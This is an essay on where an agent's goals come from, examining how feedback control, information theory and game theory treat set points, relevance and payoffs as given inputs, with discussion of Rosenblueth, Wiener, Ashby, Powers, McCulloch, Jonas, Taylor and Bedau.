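# Where an Agent's Goals Come From: What Cybernetics, Information Theory and Game Theory Take as Given

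## What a goal is and what explaining one would require

Cybernetics, information theory and game theory are mathematical theories of behaviour and communication that took their modern form in the 1940s. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, describes cybernetics as the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. Its central idea is feedback, in which a machine or an animal measures how far it is from some state and acts to shrink the gap. Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, deals with how compactly people can encode messages and how reliably they can send them over a noisy line. Game theory, which goes back to a 1944 book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, deals with choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers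 have since used these theories to understand behaviour that looks purposeful, from a bacterium swimming towards sugar to a firm setting its prices.

Each theory needs a standard for what counts as a good result before its mathematics can begin. A thermostat, a telegram and a game of chess show where each theory introduces that standard.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer. An engineer who knows the theory of feedback can work out how fast the room will reach 20 degrees and how far it will overshoot. But the 20 degrees is an input to that calculation, chosen by whoever turned the dial.

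Suppose a woman is waiting for a telegram about her brother's operation, which will say either "recovered" or "died". If these are equally likely, the telegram carries one bit of information, the amount that settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A telegram reporting a coin toss would carry the same amount. Shannon's theory can guide how either message is coded to survive noise on the line, but it doesn't measure the difference in what the two messages mean to her, which comes from her life.

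The chess player's standard is a set of numbers. A game theorist might write 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss, and these numbers and the rules together determine a best line of play, at least in principle. The rules define winning, but they do not make a player want to win. If a father wants his small daughter to beat him, the numbers are reversed, and the same reasoning gives the surest way to lose.

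Each theory describes how to achieve a goal that comes from outside the theory, as a set point in cybernetics, a standard of relevance in information theory or a payoff in game theory. This makes the theories useful for many purposes. An engineer can use the same equations to keep a room warm or a ship on its heading, because the equations don't depend on why anyone wants either result.

### Goals and purposes

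A goal is a state or outcome that directs a system's behaviour. The behaviour succeeds if it reaches the goal and fails if it does not. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has failed if it leaves the room at 12. A stone rolling downhill has no goal, because nothing has gone wrong if a ledge stops it halfway.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal more narrowly, as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. The goal may be vague, and its owner may never have put it into words. This definition suits the paper's subject, which is what people need in order to stay in control of their affairs. But the word "desired" implies that someone does the desiring. The broader definition leaves open whether anyone does, which is the question in dispute for bacteria and thermostats.

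Philosophers distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic purposes. A thing has an extrinsic purpose because someone made it or uses it for that purpose, as a fork is for eating with. It has an intrinsic purpose through its own activity or organisation. Aristotle held that living things have intrinsic purposes. An acorn's is to become an oak, regardless of what anyone wants the timber for. Kant distinguished organisms by how their parts depend on one another, and wrote that in an organism "every part is reciprocally both ends and means" (quoted in Sherman and Deacon 2007, *Teleology for the Perplexed*). He also doubted that anyone would ever explain how organisms could come from lifeless matter.

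### Three questions about any goal

The question of where a goal comes from has several meanings, and people can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

The content question is why a system has this goal and not another. The thermostat aims at 20 degrees rather than 17 because a resident turned the dial to 20, and it controls temperature rather than humidity because its designer gave it a part that responds to heat.

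The ownership question is what makes a goal the system's own, rather than its designer's, its user's or an observer's. Suppose the thermostat's dial slips overnight from 20 to 30. The thermostat works as well as it did before, the room settles at 30 degrees, and the people upstairs wake up sweating. Something has gone wrong for them but not for the thermostat. The goal was theirs, and the device's purpose is extrinsic. Chin and colleagues draw the same line in general terms, between an entity, which sets goals, and a system, which the entity deploys to achieve them. They allow any amount of overlap between the two. A person who walks to the shop for bread is both at once, whereas a resident and a thermostat are entirely separate.

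The origin question is what process produced the goal, starting from something that didn't have it. In the thermostat's case, a factory worker put the metal and plastic together, a fitter screwed the box to the wall and a resident chose the setting. The metal had no goal beforehand, so this is a complete history of how the thermostat got its goal. But the resident already wanted a warm room and passed that goal to the device. To explain how goals arose in the first place, we would have to ask the origin question again about the resident.

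The thermostat is an easy case because all three answers refer to the same people. In other cases, answering one question can leave another open. A shepherd can explain in detail why a sheepdog drives the flock left at one whistle and right at another, which settles the content of what the dog is doing. It is much less clear whether herding is the dog's own goal or the shepherd's. Hardly anyone doubts that the dog's hunger is its own, but it is hard to explain how hunger arose in a world that once had nothing hungry in it.

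### Assuming, describing and explaining

To assume a goal is to write it into the problem. An engineer sets a target temperature of 20 degrees, or a game theorist assigns a payoff of 1 to a win, and works from there. There is nothing wrong with this, just as there is nothing wrong with a navigator taking the destination from the captain.

An observer can describe a system's goal from its behaviour. A visitor who has never seen the dial could log the temperature of the room for a month, notice that it always returns to about 20 degrees after somebody opens a window, and conclude that the heating aims at 20. An economist similarly infers a household's preferences from its purchases. Such descriptions can be exact and predict what happens next without explaining where the goal came from, though people often take them for explanations because they predict so well. The visitor's log would look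 the same whether a resident chose the setting, a landlord locked it there or the dial jammed.

An explanation of a goal also has to start from something that does not already contain that goal, and it should show what would have produced a different goal.

Sherman and Deacon, a social scientist and a biological anthropologist, have pressed the first demand hardest. They imagine a forgetful watchmaker who finds the parts of a watch he once took apart. He sees that the parts fit together only in certain ways, tries the combinations until the watch runs, and concludes that watches might well form by accident from materials found in nature. He has forgotten that somebody shaped the parts to fit. Sherman and Deacon are criticising research on the origin of life that starts with components from living cells, which evolution has already shaped to work together. They argue that researchers have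 to keep purpose out of the starting conditions before they can claim to have seen it arise, and they compare this precaution to Francesco Redi's experiment of 1668, in which meat under glass bred no maggots. The same mistake is possible with any goal. A researcher who attributes a rat's search for food to a "food-seeking circuit" in its brain may have found something real about where the search is organised, but has put the goal into the circuit's name without explaining it.

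The second demand rules out explanations that would fit anything. If someone attributes the father's wish to lose at chess to his character, but would have said the same of a wish to win, mentioning his character adds nothing to the observation. Sherman makes a similar complaint about his own field in The Jim Rutt Show interview *Jeremy Sherman on the Emergence and Nature of Selves*. He says social scientists assume a motivation wherever they see effort, which he thinks is not much better than assuming a spirit.

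The demands are separate. The thermostat story fully meets the second, since a different turn of the dial would have given a different goal, but it fails the first because it relies on the resident's own goal. People explain one goal by another every day (he plays chess to please his daughter), and such an explanation is usually enough, though it leaves open how goals began.

### Who makes the criticism

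People use cybernetics, information theory and game theory to explain purposeful behaviour, but each theory takes the purpose as an input. This criticism does not show that any of the theories is false or works badly for its intended use. An engineer can use cybernetics to keep a boiler stable without explaining why anyone likes hot water. The criticism applies only when someone uses feedback, information or strategy to explain what purpose is or where it came from.

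The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a machine that corrects itself through feedback carries out the purposes of its makers and users and has none of its own.

Sherman and Deacon criticize how biologists use the word "information", which can mean either a pattern in some medium, such as the lighted dots on a screen, or what the pattern is about. They argue that calling DNA information relies on an analogy with human codes. A person looking at the molecule can see that its sequence corresponds to the structure of a protein, but the analogy doesn't explain how the sequence could be about anything without a person to read it, so the purpose still comes from the reader. They extend the complaint to purposive explanation in general, which they call truncated because to name a desire or an intention as the cause of an action is to "point to black boxes and then stop".

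Economists and philosophers know that game theory takes preferences as given, and many defend this as a sensible division of labour. The undated web essay *Game Theory* describes the theory's economic man as someone with a more or less adequate understanding of his own interests, which are in place before the game starts. In *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, Don Ross (2006) tries to reconcile the view that people are products of social dynamics with neoclassical economics and evolutionary game theory. If people are formed in this way, their preferences also have a history, which a table of payoffs leaves out.

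The joint criticism of all three theories is a composite of arguments from different works, and each part needs its own defence. Showing that Jonas was wrong about feedback, for example, would not answer the point about preferences. The likeliest candidate for a single source is *Neither Ghost nor Machine* (2018), in which Sherman tries to explain "how aims emerge from aimlessness", according to Campbell in *Jeremy Sherman on the Origins of Purpose*. The book has chapters on evolutionary theory, information and engineered machines, but no chapter title names game theory, and the publisher's description groups evolutionary theory with information theory and theories of self-organisation. The French philosopher Raymond Ruyer criticised cybernetics and information theory in *Cybernetics and the Origin of Information* (1954), which was not published in English until 2024. The essay *Remembering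 the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* ranks Ruyer's book among the most penetrating philosophical responses to cybernetics.

### Four responses to the problem

Sherman and Deacon sort the responses to the problem of purpose into four groups. They call purpose *telos*, Greek for end or aim, and use the word for functions, meanings and values as well as conscious intentions.

Preformationists hold that purpose has always existed. Some place it in the mind of God, and others hold that information is a basic ingredient of every physical pattern, down to quantum events. Such views have trouble explaining the content of goals. Even if purpose runs through all matter, we would still need to explain why one piece of matter seeks sugar and another seeks nothing.

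Eliminativists hold that purpose is an illusion left over from prescientific thought, and that talk of aims is a loose way of referring to chemical processes in brains. If they are right, goals need no explanation, but we would still have to explain why talk of goals predicts behaviour so well.

Mysterians think humans can't understand where goals come from, just as a dog can't understand how a combustion engine works. Sherman and Deacon observe that this position often merges with preformationism, because something real that nobody can derive from anything else begins to seem like a basic part of the world.

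The remaining group holds that purpose emerged from physical processes that had none. Sherman and Deacon take this position themselves, and they dismiss the other three as "halting moves" that spare people the work of explaining. That is a little hard on the eliminativists, who may be right about thermostats, and a person can be an eliminativist about thermostats and an emergentist about bacteria. But of the four positions, only emergence offers an answer to the question of how a goal could arise where there was none before. Calling purpose emergent does not explain how it arose, however. Sherman and Deacon concede that no theory of emergence known to them was adequate, and they present Deacon's contribution, a hypothetical molecular system that rebuilds itself, as a first step and a thought experiment.

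Some biologists think goals have already been explained. In *Jeremy Sherman still doesn't understand evolution* (2018), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, Jerry Coyne replied to Sherman that natural selection fully accounts for purposeful behaviour. On his account, parents who "try" to look after their young leave more offspring than indifferent parents do, so the genes behind the trying spread. This answers the content question well, because it also indicates what would have produced a different goal, namely conditions in which indifferent parents left more young. Sherman and Deacon object that selection can only begin once there are things that reproduce and have working parts, so it cannot be where purpose started. Coyne's explanation does begin with parents, genes and offspring, and much of the disagreement is about whether any of these already has a goal.

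## Feedback control: how a set point works and who sets it

Cybernetics began with an attempt to define purpose for both animals and machines. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, sorted everything an object can do into classes and called one of them teleological, meaning directed at an end. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aeroplane would be by the time a shell reached it. The three believed that scientists distrusted teleology mainly because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one, and their definition avoids that requirement.

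### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues look only at how an object changes its surroundings (its output) and how outside events change the object (its input). They ignore what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. They define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, which includes a brick falling. They then narrow this down in four steps.

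"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy it uses stays in the air around it.

They then divide active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argue that purpose is a physiological fact in voluntary action, because a person who lifts a glass of water chooses to bring it to the mouth and does not choose which muscles to contract.

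Not every machine is purposeful in this sense. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but a gun will fire just as well at random. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because reaching a goal is part of how it works. Somebody else chose the target, though, so the goal is not the torpedo's own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that their paper leaves the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose ambiguous.

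The third step introduces feedback. In an amplifier with positive feedback, part of the output returns to the input with the same sign and adds to the signal. In negative feedback, an object's distance from its goal controls its behavior, and the feedback signals restrain any output that would carry the object past the goal. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but uses no feedback, because it ends before a signal from the snake's eyes could change the movement.

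Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, swing back too hard, overshoot further and miss altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When one of these patients carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

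The last step separates behaviour that predicts from behaviour that doesn't. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

In this scheme, teleological behaviour is purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The error is the difference between the object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. The error signal arrives before the correction, so no future event has to act on the present. This was an advance because it showed how a wholly mechanical object could pursue a goal. But the definition needs a final state before there can be an error, and Rosenblueth and colleagues do not say where that state comes from. They do not claim to, and they recommend that the study of purpose set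 aside questions of causality.

### A heated room

A heating system shows exactly where the final state enters the mathematics. The thermostat described earlier switches its heater fully on or fully off. Suppose instead that the heater gives more heat the further the room is below the set point. The temperature of the room then follows this equation:

C dT/dt = k(Tₒ − T) + G(T* − T)

T is the room temperature, Tₒ the temperature outside and T* the set point. C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, and dT/dt is the rate at which the room temperature changes. The first term on the right is the heat that leaks through the walls, k units an hour for each degree of difference between inside and outside. The second term is the heat the heater supplies, G units an hour for each degree the room is below the set point.

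Let k = 1, G = 9 and Tₒ = 0, and let a resident set the dial to 20. The temperature stops changing when the two terms cancel, so that 9(20 − T) = T, which gives T = 18. At 18 degrees the room loses 18 units of heat an hour and the heater, with a shortfall of two degrees, supplies 18. The room never reaches 20, because at 20 the heater would supply no heat while the room kept losing it. A stronger heater, with G = 99, brings the room closer to 20, and the temperature settles at 19.8.

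In general, the room settles at T = (kTₒ + GT*)/(k + G), a weighted average of the outside temperature Tₒ and the set point T*. If the outside temperature drops from 0 to −10, the room cools by only one degree, to 17. If instead the resident turns the dial to 25, the room settles at 22.5.

T*, k and Tₒ are all parameters whose values come from outside the equation. The value of k depends on the walls, and Tₒ depends on the weather. The set point, T*, differs from the other two only because the people in the room judge the result by it.

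### Goals and equilibria

With these numbers the equation simplifies to C dT/dt = 10(18 − T). It also describes a passive object, such as a pan of water cooling in a larder at 18 degrees, if the pan loses 10 units of heat an hour for each degree above the air. A room and a pan that both start at 20 and have the same C will follow the same curve down to 18, though nobody would say that the pan is trying to reach 18.

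Even a passive object can obey the full equation, term by term. Consider an iron block bolted between a cold plate at 0 degrees and a warm plate at 20, where heat passes nine times as easily between the block and the warm plate as between the block and the cold one. The temperature of the warm plate serves as T*. The block settles at 18 degrees, returns there if someone heats or chills it, and drops by only one degree if the cold plate drops by ten. We therefore cannot distinguish a goal from an equilibrium (a state to which a system returns after a disturbance) by the dynamics alone.

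Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopaedia entry by Heylighen and Joslyn, distinguishes stable systems, which return to equilibrium without effort, from goal-directed systems, which have to intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. The heated room passes this test because it would cool to 0 without the heater, but the block fails. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have excluded the block at their first step, because all its energy comes from the plates.

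Energy isn't enough, though. Water boiling in an open pan stays at 100 degrees only while the gas burns. If the cook turns the gas up, more water boils off and carries the extra heat away. The pan, like the heating system, uses energy to hold a temperature against disturbance, but hardly anyone thinks that boiling water aims at 100 degrees. The heating system has a part that measures the temperature and compares it with a standard, which the pan lacks. An observer who records only temperatures would miss that part, and the 1943 method excludes internal structure. Finding the part would show how the system uses its set point, but not why the dial is set to 20.

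The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby accepted the overlap between goals and equilibria and built on it. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) calls a system stable within a region if it never leaves that region after starting there. He applies the same definition to a cube resting on a table, a ball in a trough and a thermostat. He also claimed that all isolated systems whose present state determines their next one move towards equilibrium. The web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes this claim and points out that it is too strong, since some chaotic systems never settle. If every equilibrium were a goal, almost everything would have a goal, so Ashby needed a way to say which equilibria matter to an animal.

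### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby wanted a standard for adaptive behaviour that did not depend on an experimenter's opinion. He rejected the test of whether an animal "responds correctly" to a stimulus, because "correctly" would mean whatever the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

Ashby started from the animal's survival. A man can cut his hair from four inches to one with little effect, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. Ashby calls quantities like blood pressure essential variables. An experimenter can find them by disturbing many animals of one species and seeing which changes fade and which grow until the animal dies. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within the limits the animal can survive. The sugar in human blood, for example, has to stay between roughly 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls too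 low, adrenaline makes the liver release more and the person gets hungry. When it rises too high, insulin makes the liver take sugar up, the muscles and skin remove some, and the kidneys excrete the excess.

These reactions are inborn. Ashby was more interested in learning, and his standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and further off when it blazes, and so keeps its skin at a comfortable temperature. Ashby asked how a machine could get from the first kind of behaviour to the second without instruction.

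Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four linked units. Each unit has a pivoted magnet on top and sends out a current that depends on how far the magnet has turned from its central position. Each current pushes the other units' magnets, which changes the currents those units send out. Depending on how the units are connected, all four magnets either come to rest in the centre or swing further and further out.

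When a magnet swings out by about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a switch moves to another connection, whose value Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps moving until the magnet comes back. With 25 positions on each of four switches, the machine has 390,625 possible combinations.

In one trial with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the unit pushed its own magnet outwards. The switch went through three settings that failed and stopped at the fourth, which brought the magnet back. In another trial he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he designed the machine. The homeostat reached connections that were stable with the fibre in place, but it became unstable when he removed the fibre.

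Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will make a small roll bigger until the aeroplane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but it would then change its connections until it found one that righted the plane.

The designer of a homeostat therefore does not have to choose the connections. *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Complexity Digest, 2022) explains that Ashby attributed the novelty entirely to this random switching and saw no need to credit the machine with an inner drive to change. But he still had to choose the limits. He placed the relay at 45 degrees, and at a different angle the machine might have rejected connections that it kept. An animal's limits come with its species. The kitten learns where to sit, but not how hot its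 skin may safely get. Ashby explained how a system can find new ways to reach a goal it already has, while the goal itself stays fixed as a range rather than a single number.

### Powers's hierarchy

The American engineer and physicist William T. Powers put the set point inside the organism more directly. He and two colleagues published a feedback theory of human behaviour in 1960, and he developed it in a book in 1973. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, explains the theory using a car's cruise control and a human driver. Both compare the car's speed with a desired speed and adjust the fuel. But the cruise control's desired speed, like the set point in Wiener's diagrams, comes from outside, when someone presses a button. No one can set a driver's desired speed this way. He may see a speed limit sign or hear a passenger ask him to slow down, and still speed up to annoy her.

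Powers proposed that the reference value (his term for a set point) of one feedback loop is the output of a loop above it. Only the lowest loops act on muscles. A higher loop compares what it senses with its own reference value and corrects the difference by changing the reference values of the loops below. He suggested eleven levels for humans.

Cziko describes a demonstration in which you ask a friend to hold her arm straight out and to drop it to her side as soon as you push down on her hand. When you push, she resists for a fraction of a second before the arm goes down, even though you are pushing it in the direction she means to move it. On Powers's theory, the lower loop, which is still holding the arm up, responds to the push before the higher loop can change the lower loop's reference.

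Fever is an example of a reference that changes inside the body. A person whose temperature is rising may shiver and reach for a blanket even though he is already hotter than normal, because his body is now maintaining a higher temperature. When the fever breaks, he feels hot and sweats until he cools to his earlier temperature. The physiologist Walter Cannon had already seen that demands on the body could alter the values it maintains, as McCulloch recalled in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*.

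Powers also found a way to identify a person's goal from outside. If an observer disturbs what the person is controlling, the person will correct the disturbance but let other changes pass. Someone who wants to know whether Mr Smith is walking down the street for exercise or for a newspaper can offer him a lift, or tell him the shop has run out of papers, and watch what he does.

In one computer experiment, a participant used a mouse to hold a line steady on the screen while the program pushed it about. His hand movements mirrored the pushes almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.996, although he could see only the line. Their correlation with the line itself was just 0.179. Knowing where he wanted the line to be explains his movements far better than treating them as a response to what he saw. He wanted it there because the experimenter had asked him to keep it there, and the theory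 attributes his compliance to a higher goal of doing as he was asked.

Cziko thinks living controllers differ fundamentally from engineered ones because their references come from inside them. That difference is important, but it doesn't settle whose goal a reference represents. If a manufacturer soldered a thermostat's setting at 20 degrees inside the case, where nobody could reach it, the setting would still be the manufacturer's choice. Cziko also describes a program by the psychologist Richard Marken in which several numbers drift about a screen and one of them resists when the user tries to push it off course. Cziko reports that this number feels alive, but the programmer had given it its intention.

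### The regress of set points

We can add a second controller to the heated room in the same way. Suppose the resident hands the dial to a device that compares the heater's output with a budget of B units of heat an hour, and turns T* down when the heater goes over budget and up when it stays under. With a budget of 15, the dial settles at about 16.7 degrees and the room at 15. T* is no longer a free choice, because it now settles at Tₒ + B/k + B/G. But B is still a free choice, since a budget of 18 would have returned the dial to 20 and neither equation determines which budget to use.

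A third controller could set the budget, but it would need its own standard. Cziko gives the example of Mr Smith, who wants his newspaper so that he can check share prices. He checks them because he wants to grow richer, and he wants to be richer so that he can retire at sixty. Each goal explains the one below it, but Cziko writes that sooner or later we run out of higher goals and are tempted to say just "because".

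A loop that sets another loop's goal already has a goal of its own, so adding loops only moves the question of where goals come from up a level. This regress of set points can't continue forever, because no brain has room for an endless series of loops. Having two loops set each other's set points wouldn't help, because the values they settled at would depend on how something had wired them together. The chain has to end in a set point that no loop sets, and explaining that set point would need a process that can produce set points without having one itself.

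For organisms, Cziko looks for that process in evolution, which would put inherited references at the top of the hierarchy. Principia Cybernetica Web also attributes living things' basic goal of survival to natural selection, and it names the designer as the source of the goals of thermostats and automatic pilots. In both cases the explanation comes from outside control theory.

### McCulloch's chess players

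Some cyberneticians did ask where values come from. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a paper he read at a conference in 1952, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch set out to find machines whose conduct would serve "the ends created by their association", meaning ends that arise because the machines deal with one another.

McCulloch imagined a group of machines that learn chess without being taught the rules. Each has one circuit that makes it look for an opponent and another that makes it try to win. Its opponents stop playing when it makes an illegal move, so it can work out the rules from the moves that keep a game going. McCulloch called such a machine ethical, and distinguished it from a moral machine, which has the rules in its program, and a virtuous one, whose wiring allows no illegal moves. The ethical machine can learn any game that its society plays, but it can never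 be certain of the rules. It will be confused the first time an opponent castles, because castling moves two pieces at once. If its opponents cheat consistently, it will treat the cheating as a rule.

McCulloch also doubted that goals have to form a hierarchy with one supreme goal at the top. He reported that male rats deprived of food and sex prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. He showed that a nervous system of six cells could produce such a circle if each of three circuits inhibited the next. This counts against any theory that ranks all of an animal's goals on one scale. It does not stop the regress, though, because the circle decides only which goal wins when two of them conflict, and the rat already has all three goals.

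McCulloch's chess players come closer to acquiring a new goal. In the body of the paper he gives them two desires from the start, to play and to win, but in the abstract he admits that this was "too much". If a beginner wants to play, and its opponents leave when it makes too many losing moves, it will learn what winning is and start to aim at it. The desire to win can therefore develop out of the desire to play, and an opponent with different habits would have taught the machine a different goal. This partly answers the content question and goes further than anything in the 1943 paper.

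But the opponents already know how to play chess and when to give up on a beginner, so the machine gets the goal of winning at chess from them, much as the thermostat got its 20 degrees from the resident. The machine also still has a desire to play from the start, without which it would learn nothing from an opponent who walked away.

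## The objection that a feedback machine has no purpose of its own

McCulloch had to give his chess machines a desire to play before they could learn anything. In a critique published in 1953, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that cybernetics could never account for such a desire. Sachs, in *Naturalized Teleology*, distinguishes scientific cybernetics, the study of signals, noise and feedback in electronic equipment, from philosophical cybernetics, which used the same concepts to explain animal behaviour and even abstract thought. Jonas attacked only the philosophical kind and left the engineering to specialists.

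### The pilot and the regulator

Suppose a man is steering a torpedo towards a ship. The purpose is his, and the torpedo is his instrument. Now suppose he is replaced by a regulator, a device that turns signals from the torpedo's sensors into movements of its rudder. The torpedo runs the same course and hits the same ship.

Jonas argues that once the man leaves, the purpose is in neither the regulator nor the torpedo as a whole. The regulator is a mechanical part like the others, and resists its own decay no better than they do. The torpedo as a whole had no purpose while the man was aboard, and Jonas sees no reason why it should acquire one when he leaves.

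A defender of cybernetics could answer that the regulator does exactly what the pilot did, so if he had a purpose, it must have one too. Jonas replies that the pilot steered only as a means to some further end. A description of what came in through his eyes and went out through his hands leaves out the purpose "interposed between them" (quoted in Nahas). If the pilot is merely obeying orders, the comparison with a machine is closer, but then his commander's purpose needs explaining. This is the same regress as with set points, but with people in place of loops. Jonas stops it at "the ends by which we live", which he traces to every living thing's need to keep itself alive.

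The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has a purpose of its own only if some need or concern makes the result of its behaviour matter to it.
2. A feedback mechanism consists of a part that senses, a part that acts and a connection between them.
3. Neither the parts nor the connection supplies a need or a concern.
4. Therefore a system does not have a purpose of its own merely because feedback controls it.

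Jonas also believed that a torpedo could only ever be an instrument of somebody's purpose. This stronger claim doesn't follow from these premises, because a machine might get a need from something other than its feedback.

### Picking out the goal

Jonas assumed that everyone could tell what the torpedo was aiming at. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, doubted that the 1943 definition of purpose let anyone tell even that. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) analyzes the definition almost word by word.

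One of his smaller objections was that, under the 1943 definition of behaviour, a still object behaves whenever other things move around it. A milestone, for example, would be behaving each time a lorry passed. This matters little because the next step of the classification excludes objects that supply no energy of their own.

A more serious objection is that the goal may not exist. The 1943 paper defined the goal by the object's relation to something else, but King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, and if there is no Grail, they can't be related to it. Nahas reports this objection along with a biological one, that a growing organism develops towards an adult form that doesn't exist yet. In such cases we seem to need something inside the system, such as the knights' idea of the Grail, to define the goal.

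Taylor also suspected that nobody could identify the goal of a lifeless object without implicitly relying on human purposes. Suppose a torpedo misses its ship, runs out of fuel and settles in the mud. It has reached a final condition, but we call the ship the goal and the mud a failure because we know what the navy wanted. An observer who knew nothing of navies might pick either as the goal, and either choice would fit the words "may be interpreted as directed" in the 1943 definition.

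In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that their critic "emphatically object[ed]" to almost everything in their earlier paper, and rebuked him for attacking their conception of purpose without offering one of his own. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, quotes their best-known example, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human drove it or sensors and mechanical controls guided it.

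The criticism, the reply and a rejoinder appeared one after another in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science. In the rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of his difficulties and that it had justly rebuked him for offering no alternative, but he denied that this weakened his criticisms. He then offered a conception of purpose based on belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man who sits down without thinking, and whose chair collapses, can be said to have believed it would hold him. He added that people, unlike observers, don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do.

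That remark partly answers the question about the car. A roadside observer may need only one analysis of how the car moves, but the driver knows whom he is after before he turns the key. The mechanism has nothing corresponding to this knowledge unless someone adds it. But appealing to desire makes purpose depend on something whose own origin needs explaining, and it seems to deny purposes to anything too simple to have beliefs, such as bacteria.

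### Marbles, pendulums and kidneys

Later defenders of the cybernetic approach hoped to find marks of goal-seeking in behaviour itself, so that no observer would have to choose the goal. They relied on two marks that the philosopher Ernest Nagel defined, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic with respect to some state if the system can reach that state by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to events that would otherwise keep it from that state. For instance, a mammal's blood stays at about 90 per cent water. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

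In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau objects that a marble in a bowl passes both tests, because it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back if you flick it away. The iron block between two plates raised the same problem. Bedau asks whether any further condition on the machinery would remove the problem.

Nagel thought systems like the marble were too simple, and he required a goal-directed system to be governed by independent variables. Bedau responds by hanging a pendulum from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Gravity and temperature both govern this pendulum, and neither can be worked out from the other, but the pendulum has no more of a goal than before. We could instead require two independent restoring forces. That excludes the pendulum on the rubber band, because only gravity brings it to rest, but a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath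 it would pass. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the blood and not to the other.

Nagel's revised condition drew on the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. If a mechanic disconnects the governor, the position of the weights no longer depends on the engine's speed. Nagel concluded that in a goal-directed system the balance between disturbance and correction comes from how the system is put together, and not just from the laws of nature. Bedau replies that the marble's balance also depends on how its system is put together, because the marble no longer rolls back if the bowl is smashed. His last contraption includes a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its chain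 of causes is extremely long and indirect, but the pendulum is still not goal-directed.

Bedau concludes that a system's causal workings never determine whether it has a goal, but his examples don't quite establish that. None of the six conditions he tests requires a system to have a part that compares a measurement with a standard, as a heating system does. That requirement would exclude all his pendulums. But the comparison doesn't by itself make the result matter to anything, and Bedau thinks the marble lacks a result that matters.

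He proposes that an equilibrium is not a goal if maintaining it benefits nothing. To test the idea, he adds a benefit to the marble's equilibrium. An animal might keep its balance with an organ that works like a marble in a bowl, or a person might put a real marble and bowl on a table to find out how steady the table is. The marble obeys the same forces as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. He argues that the benefit makes the difference, not the larger system around the marble. A solar system is also large and complicated, and its parts can settle into equilibrium without any of them having a goal.

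In Bedau's sense of "good for", water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, whatever a gardener wants from the plant. The plant presumably has no feelings about water. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also lasts only while water keeps arriving, but the water isn't good for it because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. Bedau admits that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools don't would take a theory of value.

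This is close to Jonas's first premise, but it is more permissive about machines. The one who benefits may be the creature itself, as when a woodpecker hunts for grubs, or someone who uses the system. A steam engine with a governor therefore has a goal because it serves the people who run it, but that doesn't make the goal the engine's own. Not every goal benefits the one who pursues it, however. A smoker who walks a mile to buy cigarettes is pursuing a goal that harms his health. To include him, Bedau would have to count getting what one wants as a benefit, or say only that creatures generally benefit from being able to pursue goals.

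### The missing agent

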